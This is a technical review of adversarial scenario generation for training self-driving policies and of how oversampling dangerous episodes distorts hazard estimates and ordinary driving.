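J_adv is the policy's expected reward against the attacker, V_max is the highest value that any state can have, and D measures how far training has moved the attacker from the original traffic model. With a discount γ of 0.99, the factor before √D is about 140 times V_max, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.00005. The attacker would then be almost indistinguishable from ordinary traffic. The experiments are much better evidence for ADV-0 than this guarantee is.

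### Working backwards from the collision

CAT can only redirect vehicles that are already in the scene, and often none of them is in a position to threaten the policy's vehicle. When Kim and Choi (2026) ran CAT for *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, it turned only 8.9 percent of recorded scenes into collisions. An alternative is to insert a new vehicle at the moment of impact and work backwards to determine how it got there.

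An earlier method of this kind, Adv-BMT, places the new vehicle at a random offset from the policy's vehicle at a fixed time. A vehicle placed in an odd position, such as sideways across a lane, needs an equally odd path to get there. In Kim and Choi's comparison, 62.3 percent of Adv-BMT's vehicles crossed the edge of the road.

Kim and Choi's method, COSTER, uses a model of ordinary traffic to choose both the time and the position. At each time step, the model predicts how fast vehicles close to the policy's vehicle might be travelling. The program then calculates the entropy of those speeds:

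H = −Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of speed range i. H is 0 if all vehicles travel at about the same speed, and 0.69 if half are stationary and half move at one speed. COSTER picks the moment with the highest entropy because mixed speeds are associated with a higher crash risk. It puts the new vehicle where the model assigns a vehicle the highest probability, then slides it into contact with the policy's vehicle. A second model then generates the new vehicle's path backwards, accounting for the surrounding vehicles at every step.

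COSTER turned 74.1 percent of scenes into collisions, and only 10.2 percent of its vehicles left the road. Kim and Choi also swapped parts between COSTER and Adv-BMT. With random placement and COSTER's path model, 51.8 percent of vehicles left the road, compared with 19.4 percent with COSTER's placement and Adv-BMT's path model. Most of the improvement in plausibility therefore came from COSTER's placement, which chooses a sensible collision.

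They then trained policies in MetaDrive on 1,000 scenes from each method and tested them on 200 ordinary scenes and a set of hard recorded scenes selected by SafeShift's danger score. Policies trained on unmodified recordings crashed in 17 percent of ordinary scenes and 32 percent of hard ones. With COSTER, the crash rates were 15 and 22 percent, and the share of ordinary scenes that the policy completed rose from 68 to 73 percent. With Adv-BMT, the crash rates were 20 and 38 percent, so training against implausible opponents can make a policy worse.

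COSTER ensures that the new vehicle would hit the policy's vehicle on its recorded path, but does not separately check that the policy could avoid the collision. It covers only collisions between vehicles, and Kim and Choi acknowledge that it may miss dangers in traffic with uniform speeds.

### Comparing opponents with real crashes

*RCG* also aims to avoid implausible opponents, and uses records of real crashes to decide which attacks look realistic. The researchers started with about 1,000 surveillance videos and discarded those with poor images, unavoidable collisions or too little footage before the crash. This left 144 crashes involving 385 road users. They estimated each road user's path from the video and labelled the manoeuvres as safe, neutral or unsafe.

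The researchers first trained a neural network on ordinary Waymo recordings to give similar driving behaviours similar representations, then adjusted it with the crash data. To generate a scene, the program samples 32 paths for the attacking vehicle and keeps the six that come closest to the policy's recent paths. It then selects the one that most resembles known unsafe behaviour. This method produced more near misses and glancing impacts than attacks that only seek a collision.

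The researchers added this selection step to CAT and to SEAL, a related method whose attackers can react during the episode. They trained policies on 400 recorded scenes and tested them on 100 ordinary scenes, 100 hard scenes and five sets of generated attacks. CAT reduced the average crash rate from 39.0 to 28.5 percent, but the share of episodes in which the policy left the road rose from 24.9 to 34.7 percent. Overall success therefore barely changed, from 36.1 to 36.8 percent.

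Adding *RCG*'s selection to CAT left the crash rate at 28.6 percent but reduced road departures to 31.0 percent, so success rose to 40.4 percent. On ordinary scenes, success was 49.8 percent after training without attacks, 50.5 percent with CAT and 52.2 percent with CAT and *RCG*. These differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. The crash videos themselves seem to have helped, because SEAL's average success was 42.8 percent with the adjusted network, compared with 38.4 percent with the network trained only on ordinary recordings.

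Three of these studies ran CAT in their own set-up. The table shows the share of tests that ended in a crash.

| Study and test scenes | Trained on recorded traffic only (%) | Trained with CAT (%) | Trained with the study's own method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0, ordinary scenes | 20.9 | 18.3 | 15.9 |
| ADV-0, average of five test sets | 32.0 | 27.9 | 24.0 |
| Kim and Choi, ordinary scenes | 17 | 18 | 15 |
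| Kim and Choi, hard scenes | 32 | 33 | 22 |
| *RCG* with CAT, average of seven test sets | 39.0 | 28.5 | 28.6 |

CAT clearly reduced crashes in two of the studies and did not reduce them at all in the third. The studies trained different policies on different scenes, and none is a neutral test because each compared CAT with its own method. Every policy in the table crashed in at least 15 percent of ordinary scenes, so these policies still have a lot to learn about driving in general, and almost any extra practice might help them.

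### Dangerous scenes for planners that use cameras

A policy that drives from camera images needs realistic images of the danger as well as plausible paths. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) builds an editable 3D model of a recorded scene and moves one of its vehicles. A path planner finds a drivable path on which that vehicle would hit the policy's vehicle if the policy's vehicle kept to its recorded path. The planner also calculates a swerve or braking manoeuvre that avoids the collision, which becomes the training label.

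The researchers made 1,060 attempts in 53 recorded scenes, and 979 gave a feasible path. They selected 259 of these for rendering, and 188 passed quality checks. For training, they combined 100 generated scenes with 100 ordinary ones from nuScenes, so about 48 percent of the training frames were generated. The generated scenes covered crossing traffic and head-on conflicts.

They fine-tuned two end-to-end planners, UniAD and SparseDrive, and tested them on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark that puts camera-based planners on a collision course. SparseDrive chooses from a fixed vocabulary of 18 basic paths, to which they added nine evasive ones. As a control, they tested SparseDrive with the larger vocabulary but without fine-tuning. The table shows collision rates in percent.

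| Planner | Frontal | Stationary | Side | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, original | 90.2 | 33.1 | 76.8 | 66.7 |
| UniAD, fine-tuned | 94.0 | 23.1 | 78.4 | 65.2 |
| SparseDrive, original | 69.0 | 56.3 | 32.8 | 52.7 |
| SparseDrive, larger vocabulary only | 74.0 | 61.0 | 36.0 | 57.0 |
| SparseDrive, larger vocabulary and fine-tuned | 50.6 | 19.7 | 14.4 | 28.2 |

SparseDrive's collision rate fell by almost half. The larger vocabulary alone cannot explain this, since it made the planner slightly worse until it was trained when to use the new paths. But the control does not show how much the same fine-tuning on ordinary scenes would have helped. In the OpenLongTail experiment, fine-tuning on randomly chosen driving accounted for most of the improvement. The reported version of SparseDrive is also the one with the best closed-loop performance, taken after two of five passes through the data.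 If the researchers chose it using NeuroNCAP itself, the 28.2 percent figure makes the planner look somewhat better than it is.

UniAD hardly improved. Its change of 1.5 points could easily be chance, even if all 2,000 test runs of each version were independent. But in an open-loop test on 20 new dangerous scenes, the distance between UniAD's plan and the calculated escape three seconds ahead fell from 16.8 to 2.0 metres. UniAD had learned to reproduce the escapes but could not use them when its own driving affected what came next. Theocharous and colleagues suggest that SparseDrive benefited from having ready-made evasive paths, but they did not test this.

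Only SparseDrive lost accuracy in ordinary driving. On the standard nuScenes test, its distance from the human driver's path after three seconds rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres, and its open-loop collision rate at that point rose from 0.23 to 0.34 percent. UniAD's results stayed about the same.

### Fifty scenes aimed at one planner

Theocharous and colleagues used the same generated scenes for both planners. Seyam and colleagues generated a separate set of 50 scenes for each of two planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. They first examined the original planners' collisions on NeuroNCAP and found that DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9 percent of its collisions and SparseDrive in 95.8 percent. The main weakness was therefore in deciding what to do, so they retrained only the part of each network that plans.

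To aim an attack at a particular planner, a program has to calculate how the planner would respond to small changes in the attacker's path. With a camera-based planner, this would mean rendering new images for every attempt. Seyam and colleagues estimate that such a search would take about 4,300 hours on a graphics processor for 50 scenes. They instead copied the decision-making part of each planner and connected it to a small network that supplies positions rather than images. The search then took about 30 hours per planner, and rendering the final 50 scenes took another 70.

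The program adjusts the attacker's steering and acceleration step by step so that the attacker meets the copied planner's path at the right moment. Other terms keep the attacker on the road, away from other vehicles and within realistic limits. To avoid finding the same attack repeatedly, the program sorts attacks into a grid of 25 cells by timing and angle of approach and keeps the closest one in each cell. It then takes the closest attack overall from each recorded scene.

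The copies are useful but imperfect predictors of the real planners' collisions. On ordinary recordings, about 60 percent of the collisions predicted by SparseDrive's copy and 67 percent of those predicted by DiffusionDrive's were also collisions for the real planner. Each copy missed over 40 percent of its planner's collisions, so the search probably fails to find many weaknesses.

During fine-tuning, the 50 scenes made up about 13.6 percent of the training samples, and the rest came from ordinary nuScenes driving. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the planners in the same way on three other sets of 50 scenes. In the first, the policy's vehicle had to recover from a disturbed position. The second had scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles, and the third had vehicles that passed close to the recorded path without being aimed at a planner. The table gives average collision rates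 on NeuroNCAP over three training runs.

| Scenes added in fine-tuning | SparseDrive (%) | DiffusionDrive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.0 | 37.5 |
| Recovery from a disturbed position | 23.8 | 34.7 |
| Scripted attacks | 17.9 | 34.3 |
| Close passes not aimed at a planner | 19.1 | 38.8 |
| Attacks aimed at SparseDrive | 12.2 | 30.8 |
| Attacks aimed at DiffusionDrive | 15.7 | 19.2 |

Each planner's collision rate roughly halved when it trained on the scenes designed to target it. Fine-tuning alone explains little of this drop, because training on the recovery scenes lowered the rates by only 4.2 and 2.8 points. The escape labels explain some of it. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell to 30.8 percent when Seyam and colleagues trained it on the scripted scenes with their calculated escapes as labels, compared with 33.1 percent when the label was always to brake.

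Performance on ordinary driving changed little. On nuScenes, the open-loop collision rate went from 0.094 to 0.088 percent for SparseDrive and from 0.079 to 0.071 percent for DiffusionDrive, which is within the variation between runs. The average distance from the human path rose from 0.609 to 0.668 metres for SparseDrive and from 0.574 to 0.580 metres for DiffusionDrive.

SparseDrive's starting collision rate is 28.0 percent here and 52.7 percent in the *CriticalScenes* study, although both used NeuroNCAP. Neither paper explains the difference, so the final collision rates are not comparable.

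### Artificial images

A planner could learn to treat flaws in artificial images as a sign of danger, which would be useless on the road. Moving a vehicle in a reconstructed scene often exposes sides that the cameras never recorded, which leaves holes or distorted shapes. Theocharous and colleagues therefore choose vehicles that the cameras saw from suitable angles, and repair the images with a generative model. They also check that a planner can still detect the moved vehicle, and remove the remaining bad scenes by hand. When the moved vehicle was 5 to 35 metres away and nothing hid it, the two planners detected it in more than 95 percent of the images.

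Seyam and colleagues generate the whole video with a generative model. Both teams froze the layers that process images so those layers could not adapt to artificial images, and mixed in real recordings. NeuroNCAP renders its scenes with a different technique from either training set, so the planners did not simply learn the quirks of one renderer. But its images are artificial too, and neither study tested a planner with real cameras in a dangerous situation.

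### General skill or patched weaknesses

If fine-tuning taught a general skill at avoiding collisions, it should matter little which planner the attacks were aimed at. This was largely true for SparseDrive, which kept 12.3 of its 15.8 points of improvement when it trained on scenes aimed at DiffusionDrive. But DiffusionDrive kept only 6.7 of its 18.3 points when it trained on scenes aimed at SparseDrive. Its collision rate was then 30.8 percent, the same as with scripted scenes and calculated escapes.

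Most of DiffusionDrive's improvement therefore seems to come from fixing particular weaknesses. The attacks that worked against it were mainly cut-ins, while those against SparseDrive also included head-on approaches and vehicles braking in front. But DiffusionDrive may have needed more practice with cut-ins in general, not cut-ins tailored to its own network. Training it on the attacks against SparseDrive, with the same proportion of cut-ins as in its own set, would help separate these explanations. The study also covers only two planners, and DiffusionDrive's result with its own scenes varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points.

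The improvements carried over to NeuroNCAP's scenarios, which were not in the training set, but they were uneven. In frontal conflicts, SparseDrive scored 4.01 out of 5 after training on its own scenes, compared with 4.13 after the scripted scenes and 4.28 after the close passes. Attacks that concentrate on a planner's worst weaknesses can leave its other weaknesses less well covered.

ADV-0 gives better evidence of a broader skill, because its policies crashed less against several kinds of attack that they had not trained on. However, its training and test scenes came from the same dataset. The scenes of Seyam and colleagues contain no pedestrians or cyclists, and the dangerous road users that *CriticalScenes* and COSTER generate are also all vehicles, so a policy that has learned to escape a cut-in may still fail when a child runs into the road.

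The transfer result means that a set of dangerous scenes may become much less useful when developers change the planner. Fine-tuning also changes the planner, so the scenes may no longer target its remaining weaknesses. Repeating the attack search on the fine-tuned planner would show whether collisions are harder to find or now just happen in other situations.

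## What oversampling does to ordinary driving

A policy trained on thousands of cut-ins may start braking for cars that are only drifting within their lane. Whether it does depends largely on how engineers choose the extra episodes. Choosing them by how they ended makes other road users look more dangerous than they are. The best action in each situation stays the same if engineers instead choose episodes by what the policy could observe at the time.

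### Choosing episodes by what the policy could observe

Suppose an archive contains one million moments with a car in the next lane, and in 1,000 of them (0.1 percent) that car is about to cut in dangerously. The policy cannot observe the other driver's intention, but it can observe whether the car is drifting towards the line. Half of the cars that are about to cut in drift first, and so do 5 percent of the others. The archive therefore contains 500 drifts that lead to a cut-in and 49,950 harmless ones, so about 1 percent of drifts are dangerous.

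Engineers can train on every drift 100 times as often, whatever happened next. The policy then gets far more practice with drifting cars, but still only 1 percent of them cut in. If s is what the policy observes, h is the hazard and g(s) is how strongly engineers oversample each situation, the training distribution is

Q(s, h) ∝ g(s) · P(s) · P(h | s)

The last factor is the true risk in each situation, and the oversampling does not touch it.

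This argument assumes that the policy has enough capacity and data to learn every situation separately. A real network uses the same parameters for all of them, so extra training on drifts can still reduce its accuracy in other situations.

### Choosing episodes by how they ended

Now suppose engineers search the archive for dangerous cut-ins and repeat them until they make up 30 percent of the training data. The effect is easiest to calculate with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds of a hazard rise by a factor of

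k = (0.3 / 0.7) / (0.001 / 0.999) ≈ 428

By Bayes' rule, the odds of a hazard after a cue are the odds before the cue multiplied by how many times more likely the cue is when a hazard follows than when none does. For a drift, that ratio is 10. Repeating the cut-ins does not change it, because half of the copies still begin with a drift. The true odds of a cut-in after a drift are therefore about 0.01, or a probability of 1 percent, while in the training data they are about 4.3, or 81 percent.

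The same factor of 428 applies to the odds after every cue:

| How many times likelier the cue is before a hazard | True risk (%) | Risk in the training data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 30 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 81 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 98 |

An imitation learner picks up these probabilities from the drivers' actions without calculating them. Suppose drivers brake at 6 metres per second squared before a cut-in and not at all otherwise. A policy that minimizes the squared error learns the average response to a drift. That average is 0.06 metres per second squared with the natural mix, which nobody would notice, but 4.9 with the oversampled mix, so the policy brakes hard for every drifting car.

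Near misses have the same drawback because engineers also select them by what happened later. They show that braking prevents a crash, but without the harmless drifts, the data don't show how often braking is necessary.

Many selection rules depend partly on what the policy can observe and partly on the outcome. The policy can observe the time to collision when a car crosses the line, but the lowest value in the whole episode depends on what both drivers did next. Waymo's difficulty score also used whole segments, so it probably selected partly by outcome.

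Hidden conditions cause the same problem even when engineers select episodes before they start. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) gives the example of a car training on roads that may be icy. Ice is rare and hard to spot, but a training program that favours difficult episodes will often choose icy roads. The car may then learn that ice is common and drive slowly in fair weather. The same selection would do much less harm if the car could detect ice reliably, because it could then slow down only on icy roads.

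### A crash costs more than a needless stop

Overestimating danger is defensible because a crash is worse than a needless stop. If a crash does harm C, a needless stop does harm B, and braking always prevents the crash, then braking is better when p · C > (1 − p) · B, where p is the probability of a hazard. This is the case when the odds of a hazard, p / (1 − p), are above B / C.

A policy that treats a crash and a needless stop as equally bad will brake when its estimated odds exceed 1. If training has inflated the odds 428 times, it brakes when the true odds exceed 1/428. A policy with accurate odds would do the same if it treated a crash as 428 times as bad as a needless stop. In the example, the policy brakes for about 100 harmless drifts for every cut-in. Most people would accept 100 mild slowdowns to avoid a serious crash, so the distorted policy could be better than an undistorted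 one that treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

Nobody chose the 428-to-1 weighting; it follows from how rare the hazard is and how much of the training data it fills. If dangerous cut-ins occurred in 0.01 percent of moments instead of 0.1 percent, the same 30 percent share would imply a weighting of about 4,300 to 1. Rarer hazards therefore count for more even if they are less severe. In reinforcement learning, the crash penalty already reflects how bad a crash is, so oversampling by outcome counts that severity twice. A crash penalty 1,000 times as large as the penalty for a needless stop would act like one 428,000 times as large.

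A single ratio also leaves out the traffic behind. Suppose another car follows 15 metres behind at 25 metres per second, and its driver takes a second to react. If both vehicles brake to a stop at the same rate, the car behind travels 25 metres further before stopping, so it hits the policy's vehicle. If one needless stop in 100 caused such a crash, the policy in the example would cause about as many crashes as it prevented.

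The policy can also slow down without making an emergency stop. Easing off the accelerator is sensible when the risk is 1 percent, but a policy that has learned a risk of 81 percent will brake hard. Engineers could avoid this by correcting the inflated estimate to recover the true risk, then setting the penalties for each outcome themselves.

### Why weights may not undo the distortion

In theory, importance weights restore the true odds. In the example, each cut-in gets a weight of 1/300 and each ordinary moment about 1.4. But large networks do not always respond to weights as expected. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) weighted the training loss of some examples up to 256 times as heavily as others. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but for most ratios the effect faded until the networks were indistinguishable from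 ones trained without weights.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) examined this result mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. The effect of the weights fades when a network can classify every training example correctly. Its loss is then close to zero on every example, so multiplying it by 256 changes little. Many networks fit the data equally well at that point, and which one training reaches depends on the implicit bias of gradient descent, its tendency towards certain solutions. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the error bound Xu and colleagues derive for new data still depends on the weights. So weights may affect how well a network generalizes even after it has fitted its training data.

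A policy that drives from camera images could easily reach this point by memorizing which drifts in the archive ended in a cut-in, instead of learning that 1 percent of drifts do.

Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, partly restores the effect of the weights. Stopping training early also preserves some of it. But the influence of a weight then depends on settings unrelated to how common cut-ins are. They studied classification, and driving policies may behave differently. In Waymo's resampling experiment, full weights nearly doubled the collision rate, so they clearly had an effect.

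Recalibration instead corrects the estimate after training. Engineers divide the policy's odds by 428, which turns 4.3 back into 0.01, and then apply their chosen cost ratio. This works for a component that estimates the probability of a cut-in, but not for one that outputs a planned trajectory, which has no odds to divide. The divisor also differs for cut-ins, hidden pedestrians and sudden braking, so engineers need to know how common each hazard is in real driving.

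### Measuring safety and caution together

The arithmetic applies to a policy that learns its training data perfectly, so measuring the effect in practice takes experiments. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, tested both sides of the trade-off. They generated highway scenes in which another vehicle cuts in or brakes hard. For each dangerous test scene, they also kept a benign twin, which is the same scene before they added the attack. A policy that always expects an attack will drive cautiously in the twin as well.

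They fine-tuned Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, on several versions of this data and ran each resulting planner in closed loop. The added scenes always made up one ninth of the training samples, but the versions differed in the escape that the planner had to copy, in particular its time headway to the vehicle ahead. In the table, a failure is an at-fault collision or leaving the drivable area. Progress is the distance covered as a share of the human driver's, compared with that of a planner trained without the added scenes.

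| Scenes added | Headway in the escapes (s) | Failures, dangerous scenes (%) | Failures, benign twins (%) | Progress, benign twins (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.8 | 5.4 | – |
| Scenes without attacks | – | 40.5 | 4.9 | +1.3 |
| Attacks, standard escapes | 0.84 | 34.0 | 3.3 | −1.1 |
| Attacks, longer headway | 1.51 | 26.7 | 1.8 | −3.7 |
| Attacks with harder braking, longer headway | 1.41 | 24.2 | 1.8 | −4.2 |
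| Another generator, standard escapes | 1.25 | 28.2 | 2.5 | −2.6 |
| Another generator, longer headway | 1.63 | 21.7 | 1.6 | −4.5 |

Among the planners trained on attacks, those that failed less in dangerous scenes mostly made less progress in harmless ones. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the headway in the escapes determines this trade-off, regardless of which program generates the attacks. The share of dangerous data was the same for all these planners, but their loss of progress varied fourfold, so engineers who adjust only that share would miss an important cause of excessive caution.

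The loss of progress was also fairly harmless. The planners failed less often in the benign twins too, and no version braked hard in more than 0.8 percent of them. On 60 ordinary recordings from another dataset, progress changed by at most one percentage point and the failure rate did not change. Some of the lost progress came from keeping a longer distance, which many passengers would consider better driving.

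The dangerous test scenes somewhat exaggerate the benefit, because the researchers chose scenes where the original planner or the one without added scenes had failed or come close to the attacker. This choice does not affect the comparison among planners trained on attacks.

### How much danger to mix in

Finding the best ratio would require training many policies that differ only in their share of dangerous data and measuring both safety and ordinary driving for each. Lu and colleagues' Waymo experiment comes close to this design. Training BC-SAC on only the hardest 1 percent of the data reduced route progress by about a fifth and did not improve safety overall, although it also reduced the amount of training data.

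*RAD-2* (2026) compared training on recordings selected for safety, recordings selected for efficiency, and a mixture of both. Training only on the safety recordings reduced efficiency, and training only on the efficiency recordings made the planner considerably less safe. The mixture gave the best balance, but three training sets are too few to find the best ratio.

*To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) used smaller shares. It trained planners on pairs of better and worse trajectories, combining 1,500 ordinary pairs with either 162 or 500 from dangerous simulated scenes, which made up about 10 or 25 percent of the total. With the smaller share, the planner broke the comfort limits in 7 of 30 ordinary scenes early in training, but the paper reports that comfort was preserved by the end.

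Comfort limits can also make the extra data less useful. The better trajectories in that study never braked harder than 4 metres per second squared, and the planner did not learn to cope with a vehicle ahead that braked at about 9.8. From 15 metres per second, the vehicle ahead would stop in 11.5 metres, while the planner's vehicle would need 28. Adding more copies of the same trajectories would not teach the planner to brake harder.

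### When dangerous training improves ordinary driving

Several studies of adversarial training found no trade-off. *LLM-attacker* (2025) trained a policy on 385 recorded scenes and dangerous versions of them. This roughly halved the crash rate in both ordinary and dangerous scenes, compared with training on the recordings alone. The policy trained with two attackers per scene crashed least, and the paper suggests that this training encouraged more conservative driving.

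*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) reports that its policy completed 77 percent of the route in ordinary scenes, compared with 67 percent for a policy trained with CAT. Its policy also drove faster (9.27 against 7.21 on the paper's speed measure) and more smoothly, with a similar collision rate. The paper concludes that its method alleviates forgetting, but CAT is also an adversarial method, so this comparison shows only that one form of adversarial training does less harm than another.

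Removing attacks that no driver could escape seems to help as well. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, a policy trained on solvable attacks completed 77.8 percent of the route in ordinary scenes and crashed slightly less than one trained on unrestricted attacks, which completed 75.7 percent. One reason may be that an unavoidable crash makes whatever came before it look more dangerous.

These results are consistent with the hazard-odds calculation, because policies that crash this often can improve with almost any extra training. A policy that already drives well has less room to improve, and its driving could get worse by more. Ye and colleagues also warn that training methods designed to produce collisions or high risk can bias a policy towards worst cases.

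### Other causes of slow driving

A policy may drive too slowly for reasons unrelated to oversampling. In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) trained a planner on 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. They also shifted the vehicle's recorded positions so that the planner could learn from situations the human drivers had not been in. Like oversampling, these shifts show a policy unusual situations more often.

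The planner was often too passive, which Vitelli and colleagues define as driving more than 5 metres per second slower than the human driver while being behind the human's position. More training data stopped helping after a point. They attribute this to causal confusion, in which a policy wrongly treats something that accompanies an action as its cause. For example, a vehicle that is stopped at one moment in a recording is usually still stopped at the next, so a policy may learn to stay stopped because it has stopped.

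They blame the artificial shifts for a different fault, the planner's occasional failure to yield to oncoming traffic near traffic lights. In their account, the unusual training data made the planner reckless rather than cautious. They did not test a planner without the shifts, so this remains their interpretation.

Labels can also make a policy less careful. When Seyam and colleagues fine-tuned SparseDrive on close passes in which the recorded driver did not react, its collision rate on ordinary recordings rose from 0.094 to 0.135 percent, although results varied widely between training runs.

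### Forgetting and how to limit it

Fine-tuning can make ordinary driving worse even when the hazard odds are correct, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Every update changes parameters that the policy also uses in other situations. If the new data contain no roundabouts, nothing in training corrects the policy when its behaviour at roundabouts gets worse. The simplest protection is to mix in ordinary recordings. Fine-tuning only the planning layers, as Seyam and colleagues did, also helps by limiting which parameters can change.

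Another protection is to keep a frozen copy of the original policy and penalize the new policy for departing from it in ordinary situations:

loss = loss on dangerous scenes + λ · difference from the frozen policy

A larger λ preserves more of the old behaviour but limits how much the planner can improve. *FeaXDrive2* (2026) uses this approach for a planner that generates each path from random noise. The fine-tuned planner and the frozen one start from the same noise, so differences between their paths come from the fine-tuning, not chance.

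Like the retention samples in *Lao Siji*, this penalty preserves the original policy's faults. Engineers also have to decide which situations count as ordinary, and a drifting car could be classified either way.

### A separate policy for emergencies

A separate emergency network could make dense learning safer for ordinary driving, and it also helps prevent forgetting. *FeaXDrive2* describes R2SE, an earlier method that adds specialist networks for difficult scenes while maintaining general driving ability. Engineers can train the specialists on any number of dangerous scenes without changing the main policy's parameters.

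The system can still switch from the ordinary policy to the emergency policy too often. If a network controls the switch and was trained on episodes selected because they ended in a crash or near miss, it will overestimate the odds that a drift is dangerous and call the emergency policy for harmless ones.

SafetyNet uses written rules for the switch. A fallback layer checks each planned path for likely collisions, traffic violations and impossible manoeuvres. If a path fails, the layer replaces it with the most similar path that passes. In simulation, this reduced collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles and uncomfortable braking events from 312.8 to 24.2. But passive driving events increased from 213.9 to 277.0, which Vitelli and colleagues consider a necessary trade-off.

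During more than 150 miles of supervised driving in San Francisco, the fallback layer was in control about 7.9 percent of the time, or almost five minutes in every hour. That makes it part of ordinary driving, so its own caution regularly affects passengers.

### The seesaw problem

Even a successful correction can create the next fault. This is the seesaw problem that Henry Liu described to Michigan Engineering.

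This could happen with the drifting car. Of every 1,000 training moments in the oversampled mix, 150 show a drift before a cut-in and 35 show a harmless drift, so the policy learns to brake for drifts. Suppose it is then hit from behind while braking for harmless ones, and engineers add 300 copies of those crashes, labelled to show that it should have kept going. Braking is now the right action in only 150 of 485 drifts, or 31 percent. A policy that picks the more likely action would stop braking for drifts, and the original crashes would return.

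New faults can also arise without any such conflict. Raising the share of cut-ins in a training set lowers the share left for other scenes, such as those with pedestrians. Forgetting can affect manoeuvres that nobody thought to include in the set.

Liu sees two possible solutions, a new network architecture, which he considers too slow and expensive, or different training data. He chooses to add near misses to the crash data, which should help a policy that brakes too late or in the wrong way. In the example above, however, this would add even more drifts that require braking. The data would also need to include harmless drifts, in roughly their natural proportion, for the policy to learn when it doesn't need to take evasive action.

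### Representative data under ISO/PAS 8800

Developers may have to justify a deliberately unbalanced dataset to safety assessors. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists representativeness, completeness, independence and traceability among the dataset properties set out in ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles.

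Completeness means that the data cover the conditions in which the system will operate, including safety-critical scenarios. A dataset with the natural mix of driving can easily be incomplete because it contains so few of these scenarios. If representativeness means matching natural frequencies, a dataset of limited size can hardly be both representative and complete. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend that training data include representative examples of typical driving as well as rare cases, which leaves room for oversampling as long as ordinary driving remains well covered.

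The specification's lifecycle begins with written dataset requirements, which developers derive from the system's safety requirements and intended operating conditions. A developer could use these to justify oversampling, stating which hazard needs more examples and why, how common it is on the road, what share it will have in training, and whether engineers selected episodes by observation or by outcome. The developer would also give the cost ratio that the selection implies and explain how they intend to correct for it. Assessors could then question the choice of 428 instead of discovering it in the policy's behaviour.

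Keeping the training and test sets independent matters more than usual with oversampled data. Information can leak between the sets when they share neighbouring frames of the same video, copies of a rare episode, or dangerous scenes generated from one recording, so each such group should go entirely in one set. Developers also need a test set with the natural mix of ordinary and dangerous driving, because a policy that brakes for every drifting car would score very well on a test set in which most drifting cars cut in.

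## How to tell whether rare-event safety has improved

Training studies usually report how often a policy collides in a set of dangerous test scenes. A policy can collide less often in these scenes without crashing less on the road, because the test set has its own mix of dangers and leaves out nearly all ordinary driving. If the test scenes come from the same generator as the training scenes, the policy may also have learned patterns that exist only in that generator. For example, moving attackers in the scenes that Theocharous and colleagues generate always travel at 15 to 30 kilometres per hour.

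Seyam and colleagues fine-tuned the planner DiffusionDrive on 50 close passes made with the program Challenger. The planner's collision rate fell from 1.67 to 0.63 percent on Challenger's own test scenes, but it did not fall on NeuroNCAP, which builds its scenes differently and tests in closed loop. Challenger's test is open-loop, and the recorded driver's path counts as correct in both training and testing, so the planner could improve there without learning to avoid anything.

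### From scene results to a road rate

To estimate a road rate, engineers can sort driving into types of scene and add up the crashes that each type contributes:

crashes per million km = Σ fᵢ · cᵢ

Here fᵢ is how many scenes of type i occur per million kilometres, and cᵢ is the probability that the policy crashes in one of them. In the invented example below, oversampling halves the crashes in dangerous cut-ins. But the new policy sometimes brakes hard when another car drifts harmlessly, and the car behind hits it.

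| Type of scene | Scenes per million km | Crash probability, old policy | Crash probability, new policy | Crashes per million km, old | Crashes per million km, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cut-in | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Harmless drift | 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Everything else | – | – | – | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | – | – | – | 2.0 | 2.3 |

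The new policy crashes 15 percent more often overall, although it adds only one crash per 25,000 drifts. A test with 1,000 harmless drifts would probably miss the increase, because the new policy has a 95 percent chance of completing them all without a crash.

The conclusion depends on how often each situation occurs and how severe the crashes are. The new policy would crash less than the old one if there were more than 160 dangerous cut-ins per million kilometres. It has 0.5 fewer cut-in crashes but 0.8 more rear-end crashes per million kilometres, so it does less harm if the average cut-in crash is more than 1.6 times as harmful as the average rear-end crash.

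The scenes within each type also need to match the severity of those on the road. If a generator makes every cut-in tighter than real drivers do, the crash probabilities will be wrong for both policies, possibly by different amounts. Any hazard that engineers leave off the list contributes zero to the estimated crash rate.

### How much driving a claim needs

If crashes happen independently at a rate of r per kilometre, the probability of driving d kilometres without one is e^(−rd). This falls to 5 percent when rd is about 3. To show with 95 percent confidence that a policy crashes less than once per 100,000 kilometres, engineers therefore need about 300,000 kilometres without a crash, or 6,000 hours at 50 kilometres per hour. If the policy crashes once, the required distance rises to about 474,000 kilometres, and if it crashes twice, to about 630,000.

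Deaths are much rarer, at about one per 91 million miles in the United States, so the same calculation requires roughly 440 million kilometres without a death. Strictly, the count also restarts whenever engineers retrain the policy, because a different policy drove the earlier kilometres.

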